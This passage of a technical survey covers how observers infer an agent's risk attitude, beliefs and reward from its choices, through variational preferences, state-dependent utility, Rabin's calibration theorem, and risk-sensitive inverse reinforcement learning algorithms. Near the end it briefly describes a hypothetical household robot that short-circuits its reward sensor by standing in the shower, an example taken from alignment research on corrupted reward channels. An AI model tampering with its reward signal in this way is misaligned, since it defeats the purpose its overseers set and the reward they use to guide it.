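*Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) starts from the same kind of data but weakens certainty-independence. Suppose the agent receives its choice of the sure 4 or the gamble for 10 only if a trusted ten-sided die shows a one, and otherwise receives nothing. This divides all the expected payoffs by ten. The robust agent still chooses the 4, because that option is now worth 0.4 and the gamble's worst case is 0.3. An agent with multiplier preferences, linear utility and $\theta = 10$ refused the original gamble, which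 it valued at 3.80, but takes the reduced one, which it values at about 0.49. Certainty-independence rules out this reversal. The weaker condition, as Strzalecki states it, requires only that the agent's preference stay the same when the sure lottery in the mixture changes but the proportion doesn't.

The resulting agents have variational preferences, in which a utility represents their risk attitude and a penalty on models represents their ambiguity attitude. The utility is again unique up to scale and zero point. If utility is unbounded, the penalty is also unique once the observer has chosen the scale. If instead all utilities lie between 0 and 10, a penalty of 10 on a model has the same effect as a penalty of 50, because some other model has no penalty and yields at most 10, so the penalised model never lowers the agent's valuation. Multiplier preferences belong to this class, and Strzalecki's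 theorem shows that the same sort of ranking determines their $\theta$.

The theorems therefore separate risk attitude from ambiguity attitude, but they require a ranking of infinitely many acts, most of which nobody will ever offer the agent. A policy shows only the option the agent chooses from each set it faces, which is far less information. Lotteries with known odds are not always necessary, since Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren found conditions that characterise the maxmin rule for acts without them.

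Identifying risk attitude with the shape of the utility is an assumption, because an agent's risk attitude can also come from how it weights probabilities. Laeven and Stadje (2023) give conditions for a rule that has a utility, a penalty on models and a function that reweights stated probabilities, with variational preferences as a special case. Suppose one agent has linear utility and treats the better outcome's stated probability $p$ as $p^2$, while another has square-root utility and takes probabilities as stated. Both value an even chance of 10 or 0 at 2.5, and they agree on every lottery that pays a single prize or nothing. They differ about an even chance of 10 or 4, which the first values at 5.5 and the second at about 6.66.

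### When money is worth more in some states than in others

The uniqueness of the beliefs depends on an assumption in the monotonicity condition. The condition compares what two acts give in a state by using the agent's ranking of things they would receive in every state. If someone would rather receive an ice cream in all weathers than an umbrella in all weathers, monotonicity implies that they don't prefer the umbrella even when it rains.

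A person who does want the umbrella in the rain violates the condition, which the observer can notice. But suppose an extra euro is worth twice as much to someone in one state as in another. That person still ranks sums of money the same way in both states and satisfies all the conditions, so an observer using the theorem will attribute the difference to their beliefs.

For an expected-utility agent with beliefs $p$ and a utility $u(x,s)$ that may depend on the state, the problem comes down to one identity:

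$$p(s)\,u(x,s) = q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x,s)\right]$$

Here $q$ can be any other beliefs that give positive probability to every state. Summing over the states shows that an agent with beliefs $q$ and the utility in square brackets gives every act the same value as the original agent. So even with a complete ranking of acts, an observer cannot identify the agent's beliefs without assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

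In the opening example of fire insurance, suppose one household thinks a fire has a 1% probability and values money twice as much after a fire as without one. Another thinks the probability is about 2% and values money equally either way. The two households would pay the same for a small amount of insurance, and they would make the same choice about any other small transfer of money between the fire and no-fire outcomes.

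The same identity connects two explanations of the original gamble. The robust agent multiplies a prize of 10 by a probability of 0.3, and the agent that values the win at 6 multiplies 6 by 0.5. But no single set of beliefs and state-dependent values can reproduce the robust agent's values for all bets. The robust agent values a bet that pays 10 on winning at 3 and a bet that pays 10 on losing at 3, but it values the pair at 10 because the pair pays 10 for certain. A risk-neutral agent with one model and fixed values for money in each state would add the two bets' values and value the pair at 6.

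In a Markov decision process, the reward usually depends on the state. A mouse gets a reward for being on the square with the cheese, so it would make little sense to require that all squares be equally good. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning therefore usually assume that the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities and infer a reward that varies from state to state, whereas the decision theorists hold the utility fixed across states and infer the beliefs. An observer who is unsure about both the beliefs and the reward can't use either method without a further assumption.

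The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni looked for evidence that could separate beliefs from state-dependent utility. Drèze considered agents who can change the probabilities of the states. For example, how much a household spends on preventing fires depends on how much worse it expects life to be after one, which its insurance purchases alone don't reveal. Karni, with Schmeidler and Vind, added hypothetical choices in which the agent is told the probabilities of the states. In a Markov decision process, the agent's actions normally change the probabilities of later states, so evidence of Drèze's kind is common, but the observer has to know what effect the agent thinks its actions have.

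### Learning from several environments

Inverse reinforcement learning has its own uniqueness results, for an agent that acts in several environments with the same reward. Cao and colleagues showed that a single policy of an entropy-regularised agent determines the reward except for one free number per state, the value of being in that state. They also proved that two policies are usually enough to determine these numbers, provided the policies come from the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities.

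For example, with 100 states and 4 actions, two policies leave 200 free numbers. Requiring both policies to come from the same reward gives 400 equations, one for each state and action. If the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant added to all rewards. The environments don't differ enough if, for instance, the agent's actions never affect where it goes next. The choices then show which action the agent prefers within a state, but not how it compares one state with another. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

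The equations may also have no solution. Then no reward makes the assumed planner produce both policies, so the observer learns that the assumption about the planner is wrong or that the reward changed.

An agent with a deadline can provide this variety within one environment, because it weighs the future differently as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues, building on work by Kim and others, prove that such an agent's changing policy can determine a reward that doesn't depend on time, if the agent can reach every state at a common time and its actions vary its path enough. The method fails if the agent must alternate between two groups of states, because adding $c$ to every reward in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the other doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

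Lazzati and Metelli consider the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the reward and wants to find the utility. One environment isn't enough here either. Utilities of $x^{0.3}$ and $x^{0.7}$ both make the agent play safe when the prize is 10, but only the second makes it gamble for 13. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities that fit the same policy can lead to completely different best policies once the rewards or the transition probabilities change. They also show that a nearly optimal policy for one such utility can be much worse under the other.

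Their Proposition 4.5 applies to environments with at least three states, two actions and two steps. If the observer knows all the best deterministic policies for every possible reward and every possible set of transition probabilities, exactly one continuous, strictly increasing utility fits, once its scale and zero point are fixed.

The gamble shows why such variety helps. We can set the utility of 0 to 0 and the utility of 10 to 10, then vary the probability of winning until the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 4. If that probability is $p$, the utility of 4 is $10p$. The agent with square-root utility is indifferent at about 0.63, so its utility of 4 is about 6.3. Each sure payment tested this way gives one point on the utility curve. A finite experiment leaves gaps between the points, although the curve must rise across them.

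Proposition 4.5 assumes that the agent trusts a single model. If the agent is robust, the experimenter will still find a switching probability for each payment, but the resulting curve will mix the agent's doubts with its utility.

Lazzati and Metelli leave open the harder problem of finding the reward and the utility together. Some progress is possible because, as they prove, utility makes no difference when nothing is uncertain. The observer can first watch the agent choose between fixed schedules of payments. Suppose there is no discounting, and the agent can have either five payments of 4 or three payments of 10 and two of nothing. An agent whose reward equals the payment prefers the second schedule, which gives a total reward of 30 rather than 20, even if its utility is the square root of that total. An agent whose reward is the square root of each payment prefers the first, which gives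 a total reward of 10 rather than about 9.49. Once the observer has learned the rewards from choices like this, the agent's choices between gambles can reveal its utility. The method depends on rewards adding up over time and on the observer knowing how the agent discounts them.

### Agents with unusual discounting

Discounting raises the same problem as caution, since an agent may choose an early reward because it is impatient or because it doesn't much want the later one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents that don't discount by a constant factor at each step. Its main case is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe people. It gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$.

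In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, in that order, and going home has a reward of 0. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$ before the purchase, so it looks better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$, and going home looks better. Skalse and Abate distinguish three agents with this reward:

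- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise and doesn't buy the membership.

Someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home might be naive, but an agent with ordinary discounting that enjoys owning a membership card and dislikes exercise would do the same.

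Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour in a single environment may not be enough to predict what an agent would do if it discounted differently, even when the observer knows exactly how it discounts now. Their result covers noisy versions of the three agents in environments that end after a limited number of steps, where the agent's choice affects the probability of at least one later state. If two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, for every reward there is another that produces the same policy under the first function but a different policy under the second. An observer therefore can't work out from a hyperbolic discounter's policy alone what it would do with ordinary discounting.

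The gamble has the same feature. Suppose the observer knows that the agent is robust, with win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, and sees it play safe. The observer still can't tell whether the agent would gamble if it trusted the even odds. It would if it values the win at 10, which would make the gamble worth 5, but not if it values the win at 7, which would make the gamble worth only 3.5. Skalse and Abate name prospect theory and other models of human risk aversion as a subject for further work.

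### Small bets and large ones

The agent with square-root utility refuses the original gamble only if its utility depends on the payoff alone. If its utility depends on total wealth, the agent takes the gamble as soon as it owns more than 2.25. Explaining why a person with ordinary savings refuses such a small gamble requires a far more sharply curved utility of wealth, which also affects which large gambles the person would accept.

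Matthew Rabin worked out these consequences in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Theorem* (2000). Suppose someone has a concave utility of wealth and would turn down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110 at every level of wealth. Rabin showed that this person must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any amount.

To see why, count the utility of the last 100 the person owns as 1 unit. They refuse the bet, so gaining 110 is worth at most 1 unit. They would refuse it again after gaining that 110. Since utility is concave, the last 100 they would then own is worth at most 10/11 of a unit, and so is the next gain of 110. Each further 110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before, so all possible gains together are worth at most

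$$1 + \frac{10}{11} + \Big(\frac{10}{11}\Big)^2 + \dots = 11$$

For losses, the harm from losing another 100 rises by at least a tenth for every 200 already lost. A loss of 1,000 therefore does at least $2(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + 1.1^3 + 1.1^4) \approx 12.2$ units of harm, more than any gain can make up for.

Assuming that the person refuses the small bet at every level of wealth is strong, but a weaker assumption also leads to strange results. If they refuse it at any wealth from 1,000 below to 5,400 above its present level, the same calculation implies that they would turn down an even chance to lose 1,000 or win 20,000, which hardly anyone would do. This is also a reason to be careful with questionnaires that use small bets to measure risk aversion.

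The other two explanations of the small refusal don't have this problem. A robust agent with linear utility that allows for win probabilities from 0.47 to 0.53 refuses to risk 100 for 110, because its worst-case average gain is $51.7 - 53 = -1.3$. It will still risk 1,000 for anything above about 1,128. A risk-neutral agent that dislikes gambling as much as losing 6 also refuses the small bet, whose average gain is 5, but it will risk 1,000 for anything above 1,012. An observer can tell the two agents apart by offering each an even chance to lose 1,000 or gain 1,100, which only the second accepts.

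Some kinds of distrust still lead to Rabin's conclusion. An agent with exponential utility and $\theta = 10$ refuses an even chance of losing 7 or winning any amount, however large. The matching agent with multiplier preferences values each gamble as the first agent does, so it also refuses, at least while it distrusts the odds.

A common reply to Rabin, which he suggested himself, is that people may care about changes in wealth rather than total wealth. Rabin combines refusals at many levels of wealth using a single utility curve. If the agent instead judges each bet by gains and losses from its current wealth, there is no single curve, and the refusals can't be combined this way. For example, an agent that counts losses 1.13 times as heavily as gains refuses to risk 100 to win 110 at any level of wealth, but will risk 1,000 to win 1,200.

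This reply keeps risk aversion as a possible explanation but makes it harder to distinguish from distrust of the odds. The robust agent accepts an even bet if $0.47 \times \text{gain}$ exceeds $0.53 \times \text{loss}$, so the gain has to be more than about 1.13 times the loss. The agent that dislikes losses uses the same rule, so the two agree about even bets of any size. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to offer a bet whose odds both agents trust completely.

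The observer also needs to know what the agent counts as a loss. Suppose the agent that dislikes losses can choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 8.40 or nothing. If it measures from zero, there are no losses, and it gambles because the average of 4.20 is more than 4. If it already thinks of the 4 as its own, gambling means gaining 4.40 or losing 4, and it takes the sure 4 because 4.40 is less than 1.13 times 4.

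## Algorithms that infer risk attitude from demonstrations

An experimenter who can change the prize, the odds and the payoff for losing can separate several explanations of an agent's caution. But an engineer usually has only demonstrations, which are recordings of what drivers, passengers or investors did, and wants an algorithm that estimates the demonstrator's risk attitude from them. Researchers in this field call the demonstrator "the expert", regardless of skill.

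Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three problems for an expert that maximises the expected utility of its return. The observer can take the reward as given and learn the utility, take the utility as given and learn the reward, or try to learn both. The original gamble shows how much harder the last problem is. Suppose the expert has utility $x^a$, values the win at $w$ and takes a sure 4 over an even chance of winning. The choice shows only that

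$$\tfrac12 w^a \le 4^a, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad w \le 4 \cdot 2^{1/a}$$

An observer who knows the win is worth 10 learns that the exponent $a$ is at most about 0.76, and one who knows $a$ is one half learns that the win is worth at most 16. An observer who knows neither can't rule out any value of the win, because every value fits if $a$ is small enough.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the second problem with a linear utility. Lazzati and Metelli call the third problem the most interesting because it assumes the least. They solve the first, which they see as a step toward the third and as useful in itself, for example for predicting what the same person would do in a new environment.

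### Known reward, unknown attitude

Lazzati and Metelli's first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests a utility that somebody proposes. It calculates how much expected utility the expert gave up, if that really was its utility:

$$C(U) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(G)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[U(G)]$$

The score is zero if the expert's policy was the best available under $U$. Given recordings from several environments, the algorithm adds up the scores and accepts $U$ if the total is at most a threshold $\Delta$.

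Suppose the expert takes a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or 0, but takes the gamble when the sure payment is only 2. Scale every candidate utility so that 0 has utility 0 and 10 has utility 10. The gamble is then always worth 5, and the scores are:

| Candidate utility | Refusing the gamble for 4 | Taking the gamble over 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x^{0.7}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
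| $x^{0.5}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x^{0.3}$ | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm accepts the two middle utilities and rejects the others. With a threshold of 1, it also accepts the straight line, so a risk-neutral expert that made a mistake could again explain the demonstrations. The threshold therefore allows for noise in the data and also limits how bad the observer thinks the expert's choices may be.

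In a real environment, the algorithm has to estimate both terms. The expert's expected utility is easier to estimate, because the algorithm can calculate the return of each recorded demonstration and average the utilities of those returns. To find the best possible expected utility, it first estimates the transition probabilities by sampling every action in every state from a simulator. Then it plans with the total reward so far included in the state. To keep the number of totals manageable, it rounds each reward to a grid, so that many histories share a total. A finer grid gives a more accurate estimate but takes longer to compute.

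Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, CATY-UL very probably classifies correctly every utility whose true score is more than $\epsilon$ from the threshold. For a single proposed utility, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. For a whole class of utilities at once, their bound on this number grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by sixteen.

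The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a utility that fits the demonstrations. It starts from any increasing utility, finds the best policy for it, and compares that policy's returns with the expert's. It then lowers the utility of returns that the policy obtains more often than the expert and raises the utility of returns that the expert obtains more often. It replaces the result with the nearest curve that is increasing and nowhere steeper than a chosen limit, and repeats. This procedure is a form of gradient descent on the score $C(U)$, which is convex in $U$ because the best expected utility is a maximum of linear functions of $U$. Any local minimum of the score is therefore a global minimum.

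In the original gamble, only the returns 0, 4 and 10 matter. Under a linear utility, the best action is to gamble, which returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, but the expert always takes the safe 4. With a step size of 0.5, the first step raises the utility of 4 from 4 to 4.5, and the correction resets the utilities of 0 and 10 to 0 and 10. A second step raises the utility of 4 to 5, which makes the safe action as good as the gamble and so consistent with the expert's choice. A search that started with a utility of 7 for the safe payment would not have moved, because that utility already fits the expert's choice.

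The utility that TRACTOR-UL returns therefore depends on the starting point. Lazzati and Metelli guarantee that this utility has a score of at most $\epsilon$, but it may be quite different from the expert's own utility unless the demonstrations come from a wide variety of environments.

### Fifteen people and their past winnings

Lazzati and Metelli questioned 15 members of their laboratory to see whether people behave as the model implies. They gave the participants a full description of a small decision problem with five steps and monetary rewards, and asked them what they would do in each state at each step, for different amounts of money already earned. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on their past earnings.

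The result is evidence against most earlier methods, which assume that the past doesn't affect an agent's choices. It is weaker evidence for expected utility. People may also become bolder after winning if they judge each bet by gains and losses from some reference point, or if they want money less once they have some. The other five participants need not be risk-neutral, since an agent with exponential utility also ignores its past earnings. The study also had few participants, and they described their choices in a hypothetical problem.

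When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on these answers, it converged much faster with very large steps. For one participant, a step size of 100 worked best. They explain this partly by the large number of utilities that fit data from a single environment. In the gamble, for example, a step of 100 raises the utility of 4 from 4 to 104, and if the slope may not exceed 2, the correction brings it back to 8. That fits the data, because any value from 5 upwards does. With several environments, fewer utilities fit, and in simulations the best step size could be much smaller.

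### Surprises and model sets

An agent can also apply its risk attitude to each surprise along the way instead of to the total return. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) study such an agent in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. It learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. After each step, an ordinary Q-learner subtracts its old estimate from the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached, then adds a fraction of the difference to the estimate. Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent first passes this difference through a curve $v$, which may, for instance, give disappointments more weight than pleasant surprises.

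Suppose disappointments count $k$ times as much. The agent's estimate $Q$ of the original gamble settles where the two kinds of surprise balance:

$$\tfrac12 (10 - Q) = \tfrac12\, k\, Q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = \frac{10}{1+k}$$

The agent chooses the safe option if $k$ is above 1.5. With $k = 7/3$, it values the gamble at 3, as does the robust agent with win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7.

Ratliff and Mazumdar observe which actions the agent takes in which states. They treat the rewards and transition probabilities as known, choose a family of curves, and look for the member that makes the observed actions most probable. They search by gradient descent and prove that the derivatives it needs solve an equation much like Bellman's. The problem isn't convex, so in their tests they start from several random points and keep the best result.

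The agents in these tests were all simulated. In one test, an agent crossed a grid where each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.93. The algorithm was given 1,000 of the agent's paths and the correct family of curves. The average total variation distance between the learned and true policies was at most 0.047, where 0 means identical choice probabilities and 1 means no actions in common. The learned policy reproduced the agent's most likely path in every case.

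In a more realistic test, the agent's curve was concave for gains and convex for losses, as in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Ratliff and Mazumdar fitted a curve from the wrong family, an exponential, which bends only one way. The average distance rose to 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct family, but the learned policy still reproduced the most likely path. So an algorithm can predict the agent's route and still be wrong about its attitude to losses.

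In the other example, passengers decide whether to take a ride now or wait for the surge price to change. Ratliff and Mazumdar built the environment from prices and travel times in Washington, D.C., again with simulated passengers. They set the reward for a ride to the passenger's satisfaction minus the fare, and assumed that satisfaction declines steadily with time. A real passenger who waits may simply be in no hurry, but an algorithm that treats satisfaction as known can only attribute the waiting to the passenger's attitude to gains and losses.

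Work on risk attitudes in inverse reinforcement learning began with Majumdar, Singh and colleagues in 2017, who studied people in a driving simulator. They modelled each person with a coherent risk measure, a way of valuing uncertain losses that satisfies a few conditions, such as that doubling every loss doubles the measured risk. A standard theorem shows that, under mild conditions, every such measure is the worst expected loss over some set of probability models, called the risk envelope. *Active Learning For Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Zhao, 2019) accordingly describes the method as one for people who act on a set of subjectively distorted probabilities instead of a single distribution.

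The method is called "risk-sensitive" inverse reinforcement learning, but a risk envelope is the same thing as a robust planner's set of models. If the observer knows the payoffs, each choice narrows the set. An agent that takes a sure 4 over an even chance of winning 10 must consider some win probability of at most 0.4. If it accepts the gamble once the prize is 13, the lowest win probability it considers is at least $4/13 \approx 0.31$. As with conditional value at risk, these choices can't show whether the agent distrusts the odds or dislikes risk.

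According to Lazzati and Metelli, this work and its 2018 extension by Singh and colleagues use a more restricted environment than a Markov decision process. At each stage the same chance event affects every action. For example, a driver can prepare for and react to another car's swerve, but can't make it more or less likely. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar's inverse decision modelling also fits traits of the decision-maker, such as optimism and flexibility, to observed decisions.

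### Known attitude, unknown reward

The second problem is less familiar when the expert is cautious. Suppose the observer knows that the expert is robust and knows its model set $\mathcal{Q}_{s,a}$ for each action in each state. If the expert also chooses noisily, as an entropy-regularised agent does, the observer can adapt the formula of Cao and colleagues by replacing the nominal average with the worst one:

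$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_Q[v(s')]$$

The value function $v$ is as free as before, so one number per state remains undetermined. An observer who knows the model set can learn just as much about the reward as one who watches an expert that trusts its model.

If the observer gets the model set wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too. The robust expert in the first example accepts a sure 3 in place of the gamble, so an observer who thinks the expert trusts the even odds concludes that the win is worth 6 instead of 10.

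The term "robust inverse reinforcement learning" covers two different things, robust experts and robust learners. A robust learner is an algorithm that is itself cautious, even if the experts it learned from trusted their model completely. For example, an algorithm that learns from drivers on dry roads may later have to drive in the rain, so it plans for transition probabilities other than those in the recordings.

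A learner that confuses risk attitude with reward can count the same caution twice. Suppose it makes this mistake about the robust expert and values the win at 6. If it then plans cautiously, with the same lowest win probability of 0.3, it values the gamble at 1.8. It would therefore choose a sure 2 over the gamble, even though the expert would gamble.

### Learning both at once

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues also tried to estimate the reward and the risk measure together. Being able to fit both doesn't mean the data determine both. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) note that Singh and colleagues had proved identifiability only for single decisions and under assumptions that include a known, strictly convex cost, and describe the wider question as largely unresolved. Lazzati and Metelli mention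 a 2024 preprint by Cao, Wu and Xu that gives conditions for identifying two utilities and a discounting scheme. Those utilities apply to the reward at each stage rather than to the total, so they play much the same role as a reward.

Cheng and colleagues make progress by letting the learner design the choices the expert faces. In their model, the expert assigns a cost to each state and evaluates uncertain costs using a weighted mixture of averages over the worst outcomes. The learner isn't given the costs or the weights, but it can set the probability that each action leads to each state.

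A traveller may arrive on time (a loss of 0), be delayed, or have the trip cancelled (a loss of 1). The traveller might be risk-neutral and assign a delay a loss of 0.3, or might judge each option by its average loss over the worst half of outcomes and assign a delay a loss of 0.6. Under both hypotheses, the traveller is indifferent between a certain delay and a 30% chance of cancellation. Under the second, the worst half of outcomes contains the entire 30%, so the average loss is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$.

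A different question separates the two:

| Traveller | 50% chance of delay | 20% chance of cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, delay costs 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Worst half only, delay costs 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The risk-neutral traveller risks the delay, and the other risks the cancellation. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a question exists for any two different candidates, given some technical conditions and at least three states with different costs. Two costs would not be enough, because if the trip could only be on time or cancelled, everybody would choose the lower chance of cancellation, whatever their attitude to risk.

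The first version of the paper assumes the learner has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. After each answer, the learner multiplies its confidence in each candidate by $e^{-kr}$, where $r$ is the candidate's regret and $k$ sets the speed of learning. Regret is the extra risk the chosen option would carry if that candidate were correct. If the traveller risks the cancellation, the risk-neutral candidate has a regret of 0.05. With $k = 4$, the learner's confidence in it relative to the other candidate falls to about 82% of what it was, and after about 23 such answers it falls to a hundredth of its starting value.

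In simulations with 36 candidates, a learner that asked random questions eventually identified the expert's costs and risk measure, but it needed up to 5,000 rounds. It needed far fewer when it chose questions on which the likelier candidates disagreed strongly. In a December 2025 revision, Cheng and colleagues use adaptive questions with two possible answers. They prove that finitely many answers can identify the risk attitude, and report good results with fewer than 50 questions.

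In another test, the true attitude wasn't on the list of candidates. The learner with designed questions eventually settled on the closest candidate and treated it as correct, while the learner with random questions didn't settle on any. This may be because the true parameter, 0.24, was midway between two candidates, 0.22 and 0.26. Neither learner can report that every candidate is wrong.

The methods compare as follows:

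| Method | Observes | Holds fixed | Infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazzati and Metelli | Courses of events in one or more environments | The reward, and one utility for all environments | The utility of the total return |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Actions taken in each state | The reward, the transition probabilities and a family of curves | The curve applied to surprises |
| Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, reward given | Choices in a driving simulator | The reward, and chance events that actions can't influence | The risk envelope |
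| Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, reward not given | The same kind of choices | Chance events that actions can't influence | The reward and the risk envelope |
| Cheng and colleagues, first version | Choices in environments that the learner designs | The probabilities, a finite list of candidates, and costs that depend only on the state | The costs, the risk measure and, over many steps, the discount factor |

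Among the methods that infer both risk attitude and reward, Cheng and colleagues' has the clearest source of identifying power. The expert faces many choices with different probabilities while the cost of each state stays fixed, so each answer gives more evidence about the same few unknown numbers. Using a finite list of candidates makes the search easier, but it can't separate two candidates that predict the same answer to every question.

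The costs must depend only on the state. Suppose the delay is a risk of going by train and the cancellation a risk of flying. If the risk-neutral traveller dislikes trains by more than 0.05, they will fly, and so will the traveller who looks only at the worst half, so the question no longer separates the two hypotheses. Cheng and colleagues leave costs that depend on the action for later work. They suggest recording past actions in the state, which would also limit the environments that the learner can design.

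## The cost of acting on the wrong decomposition

A helper who only has to copy the observed agent's choices doesn't need to separate its risk attitude from its reward. If the agent always takes a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or 0, the helper takes the 4 too, whether the agent distrusts the odds or dislikes gambling. Lazzati and Metelli note that an imitator can learn the policy directly, without learning the utility.

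Copying the agent's behaviour isn't enough if the helper faces a choice the agent never made, or if it should do better than the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give both as reasons for learning a reward instead of a policy. The helper then has to decide which features of the agent's behaviour carry over to the new situation, and that depends on the decomposition.

The cost of a wrong answer is the helper's regret, its shortfall against the best possible policy:

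$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ if $R$ is the true reward, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected return of any policy.

### If any reward is possible

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that see a distorted version of their reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot may be collecting a false reward if it stays in the shower, but the reading it gets for baking cakes may be the false one instead.

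Armstrong and Mindermann treat an irrational agent's policy as a similarly distorted signal of its reward. They take the following bound from Everitt and colleagues, which holds for every policy $\pi$ that a helper might follow:

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\, \max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s)$$

Whatever the helper does, some reward makes its policy at least half as bad as the worst policy could be under any reward.

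The proof compares each reward with its negative. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest possible expected returns under $R$, and let $G$ be the helper's expected return under $R$. The helper's regret under $R$ is $M - G$. Under $-R$, the best possible return is $-m$ and the helper's is $-G$, so its regret is $G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one is at least $(M - m)/2$. Choosing the $R$ with the largest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the bound.

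In the original gamble, playing safe has an expected regret of 1 if the agent wants money, and gambling has the same expected regret if the agent wants to lose money. A helper that tosses a coin to choose has an expected regret of one half in either case, which is the lowest it can guarantee. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example with two states, only one of which carries a reward. If the helper doesn't know which, the best it can do is alternate between them, losing half the attainable value.

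The proof works only if the helper must treat both $R$ and $-R$ as possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann can assume this because they allow any planner, which makes every reward compatible with the observed policy. If the agent's attitude to uncertainty is the only unknown part of the planner, the bound can fail because the dominance limit excludes some rewards.

Suppose the rewards for winning, losing and playing safe can each be anything from −1 to 1. Before the helper sees the agent act, the worst possible regret is 2, and choosing between the safe action and the gamble by coin toss guarantees a regret of at most 1. Now suppose the agent plays safe, which rules out rewards that make the safe action worse than both results of the gamble. The regret from playing safe is then at most 1, reached when winning gives 1 and the other two results give −1, while the regret from gambling can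 still be 2. A helper that plays safe with probability 2/3 has a regret of at most 2/3, which is a third of the worst possible regret, compared with half for the coin toss before the agent acted.

That improvement applies to the choice the agent faced. If the helper has to choose between two actions the agent never had, and nothing links their rewards to the old ones, both $R$ and $-R$ are possible again and the bound applies in full. To do better, the helper has to assume some connection between the situations, such as that the agent wants money in all of them and at most pays a fixed fee for gambling.

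### A helper who believes in the fee

Suppose the agent is in fact robust. It wants money and allows for win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. The helper has seen it refuse the original gamble and concludes that it is risk-neutral but loses 2 whenever it gambles. The helper must now choose for the agent between a sure 40 and a gamble, at nominally even odds, for 100 or nothing.

The helper values the gamble at $50 - 2 = 48$ and takes it. The robust agent values it at $0.3 \times 100 = 30$, so the helper's choice leaves the agent 10 worse off by the agent's own valuation. The two explanations gave the same value for the original gamble because distrust and the fee each reduced it by 2. At ten times the stakes, the fee still reduces the value by 2, but distrust reduces it by 20.

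Whether this is a loss depends on how one measures it. If the odds are even, the gamble pays 50 on average, which is 10 more than the agent's own choice would have earned. Regret as defined above, with money as the reward and the nominal model as the truth, is then zero. If the probability of winning is really 0.3, the gamble pays only 30 on average, and the helper has lost the agent 10. The usual definition of regret measures only average return, so a helper can have zero regret while ignoring the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

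The same wrong belief can also lead to a loss by both measures. Suppose the choice is again between a sure 4 and a gamble on 10 or nothing, but a source that the agent trusts has confirmed the even odds. The robust agent would value the gamble at 5 and take it. The helper still subtracts the fee, values the gamble at 3 and takes the sure 4, so the agent loses 1 both on average and by its own valuation.

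### Which errors about the planner do harm

Every planner an observer could write down is at least slightly wrong about real people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore examines how small this error must be for the inferred reward to be reliable. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a fuller answer for three standard planners: perfectly optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised.

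An error counts as harmless if every reward the observer might infer ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A weaker standard requires only that each of these rewards have the same best policies as the true reward.

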